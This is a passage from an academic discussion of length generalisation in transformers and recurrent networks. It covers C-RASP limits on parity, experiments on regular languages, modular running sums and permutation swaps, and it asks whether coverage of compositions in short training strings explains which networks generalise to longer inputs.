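Transformers do generalise in length on many other tasks, and C-RASP gives the best available account of which ones. A C-RASP program runs yes-or-no tests at each position in a string. The simplest tests check for a particular symbol at that position. Others combine tests with "and" and "not", or use counts. A counting test takes the number of positions so far that pass each of several tests, multiplies each number by a fixed integer, adds the results and compares the total with a constant. For example,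 a program can check whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s by testing whether the count of *a*s minus the count of *b*s is at least 1.

No C-RASP program can compute parity. As a string of 1s grows, the right answer keeps alternating between odd and even, but every true-or-false test in a C-RASP program eventually settles on one value. The simplest tests settle at once. Once the tests inside a count have settled, the total either stays the same or changes by a fixed amount with each added 1. It can then cross the constant it is compared with at most once more, so the comparison settles too.

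Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers without position labels generalise in length on every task that a C-RASP program can solve, given an idealised way of learning. The idealised learner trains on ever longer strings and eventually settles on the right algorithm, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), so the theorem doesn't guarantee that strings of 50 symbols are enough for any particular task. Huang and colleagues also tested trained transformers on a range of problems. The transformers generalised on those that C-RASP with added position information can express and failed on the others, according to Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*.

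Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an algorithm that decides from a regular language's syntactic monoid whether the language has a C-RASP program. They also trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using 10,000 words of up to 50 symbols for each and holding out a fifth. After each symbol, the network had to predict the state of the language's automaton. The networks had no position labels, and a separator between symbols prevented them from getting the answer directly from the latest symbol.

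Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 500 symbols on languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 on the others. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose each language's network size and learning rate by accuracy on the longest test strings, and their main charts show the best random seed. Both choices favour success, which makes the failures more convincing and the successes less typical. The same split appeared when they averaged five seeds that had perfect accuracy at the training lengths.

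One of the simplest failures with full coverage is on a task whose monoid is almost as small as parity's. The strings contain *a*, *b* and a filler *e*, and the network has to track whether the last letter other than *e* was a *b*. There are three classes and nine compositions, and strings of two symbols are long enough to show all nine. The network fails because C-RASP can remember earlier letters only by counting them, and the order of the *a*s and *b*s can't be recovered from their counts.

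The same difficulty distinguishes two similar languages. Strings in (*ab* + *bbaa*)* are chains of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and strings in (*ab* + *aabb*)* are chains of *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers generalised on the first but not on the second. The surplus at any point in a string is the number of *a*s so far minus the number of *b*s.

- In (*ab* + *aabb*)*, the surplus is 1 both after the first *a* of a block and after *aab*. From either point, reading *ba* leads to the first situation and reading *baab* leads to the second. Neither string changes the surplus, and a word can contain any number of them in any order. The network therefore has to remember which came last, just as in the filler task.
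- In (*ab* + *bbaa*)*, the surplus is −1 both after the first *b* of a long block and after *bba*. No continuation is allowed from both points, since one requires a *b* next and the other an *a*. Counting can tell them apart. The number of times the surplus has been −1, minus twice the number of times it has been −2, is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second.

Coverage does not predict this result. Enumerating the two monoids by hand gives 36 classes and 1,296 pairs for (*ab* + *bbaa*)*, and 21 classes and 441 pairs for (*ab* + *aabb*)*. In both, any pair fits into 12 symbols, far below the training limit of 50. The transformers generalised on (*ab* + *bbaa*)*, which has the larger table.

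More data did not help either, as the pattern did not change when Yang, Veseli and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the languages with 100,000 words each instead of 10,000. It also held for a second set of 50 languages with deeper nesting, for which they trained on words of up to 200 symbols.

Coverage can still matter for languages that have C-RASP programs. Every bounded bracket language has one, so the theory allows success on D_12, yet Pert and colleagues' transformer without position labels scored only 81.3% on it after training on strings of up to 40 symbols. Yang, Veseli and colleagues supervised every position, whereas Pert and colleagues supervised only the final verdict, and the two experiments differ in other ways too. But C-RASP doesn't give a figure for how long the training strings must be, as Henry and colleagues point out, so training length may still decide whether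 a transformer learns a language that it could in principle handle.

### One rule for every step

In their simplest task, Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another, with start and end points between 0 and 155 and sequences of up to 50 numbers. The networks then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. At each step, the network only has to find the last number written, check whether it is the end point and, if not, write the next number. Short sequences can start anywhere, so together they contain every step that a long one needs.

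The same idea applies to the hidden states of a recurrent network. Suppose the task is to keep a running total modulo 10, and the network's state vectors fall into ten separate regions, one for each total. If reading the digit *d* moves every vector in the region for total *t* to the region for *t* + *d* (modulo 10), the network keeps the correct total for sequences of any length. This gives 10 × 10 = 100 conditions, one for each pair of total and digit, and longer sequences add no new ones.

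But each condition applies to every vector in a region, and training visits only some of those vectors, so the hidden-state drift described earlier can still cause failures on long sequences.

Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to learn such a reusable step an "induction bias", after mathematical induction. They measured it by comparing the number of examples a single network needs to learn all lengths up to a maximum with the total needed by separate networks that each learn one length. For sums modulo 5 with written-out running totals, a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate transformers together, so training on other lengths made learning less efficient. Recurrent networks that gave the running total after each symbol needed far fewer examples to learn all lengths together than separately. Across the settings, the networks that shared learning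 between lengths were also the ones that generalised to longer strings.

Their most useful comparison for coverage builds training sets from the shortest sequences first, adding longer ones only when the shorter ones run out. One recurrent network, which multiplies its state by a matrix chosen by the input symbol, needed 225 sequences for sums modulo 15, about 2,500 for sums modulo 50 and about 5,600 for sums modulo 75. These are almost exactly the numbers of possible two-symbol sequences (15², 50² and 75²). So a training set of mostly two-symbol sequences, with about one example of each transition, was enough for the network to handle sequences of up to 30 symbols. Valvoda and colleagues' LSTM needed about 400 examples per transition.

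The recurrent network needed examples of every transition, but the transformer seems to have succeeded only once its training data included every length up to the full ten symbols. To learn sums modulo 3 for up to ten symbols, with running totals written out, it needed about 28,800 sequences. There are 29,520 sequences of two to nine symbols, some of which were held out for validation. For sums modulo 5 it needed 2.4 million sequences, and there are 2.44 million of two to nine symbols.

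In *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) report the most extreme case of learning from short sequences. They trained a recurrent network with 507,000 parameters to output the running total modulo 10 after each digit, using sequences of 5 to 20 digits. They tested it on streams of two million digits, 100,000 times the longest training length. Networks trained from six of the ten random seeds made no mistakes. A network that tracked the full total instead of the total modulo 10 would have encountered totals of at most 180 in training and about nine million in the test.

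The other four seeds ended at 84.4%, 67.6%, 20.1% and chance. Each followed a consistent wrong rule, and the one that ended at 67.6% settled there only after about 2,700 digits. The best of 50 runs with five other designs scored 30.3% at the greatest length. Training sequences of this kind contain all 100 transitions many times, so coverage cannot explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. Shorter tests would not have shown the difference between designs, because at ten times the training length a standard gated recurrent network scored 96.8%, against 96.6% for Thornton and colleagues' network.

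Reusing the same computation does not guarantee generalisation to longer sequences. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies one block repeatedly, once for each swap in a sequence of swaps among five objects. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps and began from random arrangements, so any of the 1,200 transitions (120 arrangements times 10 possible swaps) could occur at the first swap. A model that merges groups of swaps would also have found every composition in the training examples, because four swaps can produce any rearrangement and so eight can produce any pair of rearrangements.

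| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reused layer | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Seven separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% | near zero |
| Four reused layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |

Reusing the block extended the range, but accuracy fell much faster than it would have if each swap had a small, constant and independent chance of error. In that case, 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30. The block must have learned something that mostly worked up to 19 repetitions, nearly twice the training maximum, and broke down soon after.

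How Jung and colleagues presented the input mattered just as much. In the one-layer network, adding standard absolute position labels cut accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. Spelling out each swap as a sentence, still with position labels, cut it further to 0.3%, although the transitions were the same in all three cases.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A defender of the coverage claim can accept these failures and argue that coverage is necessary for length generalisation but not sufficient. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' own conjecture has this form. They expect a transformer to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. Only the last condition concerns the data. Parity without written steps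 fails the second condition, however well the training data covers the task.

Their counting task shows that the last condition involves more than coverage of steps. When all training sequences had the same length, the transformers did not generalise at all. Such sequences can still contain every step from one number to the next, but they also let a network learn to stop after a fixed number of steps.

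This reply fits cycle navigation, the prefix languages, the languages without a C-RASP program, Jung and colleagues' swaps, and the runs in which Thornton and colleagues' network failed. In all of these cases the data contained the compositions, and the network lacked something else. But accepting the reply means giving up part of the original claim, because these networks were not limited by compositions missing from short training strings.

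Only experiments in which some compositions are missing can provide evidence that coverage is necessary. Ebrahimi and colleagues' shortest-first training sets provide some evidence, because their recurrent network needed about as many sequences as there were transitions. Thornton and colleagues' experiment cannot test this, since no transition was ever missing. Two earlier results count against strict necessity. Pert and colleagues' tree network was perfect on D_6 although its accepted training strings lacked many deep merges, and Jeong and colleagues' networks completed a table from 40% of its entries. Coverage therefore seems necessary only where a network cannot infer the missing entries from the others.

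A second reply is that the tenfold increase in data in Yang, Veseli and colleagues' experiment could not add any case that needs more than 50 symbols, because the extra words were no longer than that. But no composition in the filler task or the two languages built from short blocks needs more than 12 symbols. The experiment with words of up to 200 symbols weakens the reply further, although it used different languages and so doesn't show what longer words would have done for the first set. The reply works only if the cases that matter for the transformer's generalisation are something other than pairs of classes.

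### What counts as a new case

The last reply is that the architecture determines which cases are new. Hattie Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer which solves parity in one pass must count all the 1s and then decide whether the count is odd or even. For such a network, every count is a separate case. Training strings of 40 symbols give counts of at most 40, but about 91% of Pert and colleagues' test strings have higher counts. Coverage is therefore thin for this network, and the claim correctly predicts failure.

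Hattie Zhou and colleagues' method for parity fits this reading. They labelled each position with a letter and had the transformer write the label of each 1 in turn, followed by a plus or minus sign for the parity so far. Each new sign depends only on the one before it, so a longer string requires no sums that were missing from training. Most runs became perfect on strings of 50 symbols once the training strings were longer than 35. Reverse-order addition works for the same reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers also wrote out running totals but failed at twice the training length. Their text had no such position labels, and the unfamiliar step may have been finding the next symbol to add.

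Jung and colleagues' result can be read similarly. Their network applied its block once for each swap, so every test with more than ten swaps required more repetitions than it had run in training. In one model, running 25% more repetitions than swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, and tripling the repetitions gave 24.4%. The number of repetitions therefore affects the answer, but adjusting it did not make the model accurate on the longest sequences.

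After a network fails, someone can always find a unit that was missing from its training data, so this reply is testable only if the researcher chooses the unit beforehand. If Pert and colleagues' transformers had mastered every sum up to 40 and guessed on the rest, they would have scored about 54.5% on parity. They scored 49.9%, so either they had not learned those sums or they could not use them in longer strings. A clearer test would train a transformer until it is perfect on parity at 40 symbols, then give it strings of 100 symbols with only twenty 1s. If unfamiliar sums are the obstacle, it should get these strings right and fail when the number of 1s rises above 40.
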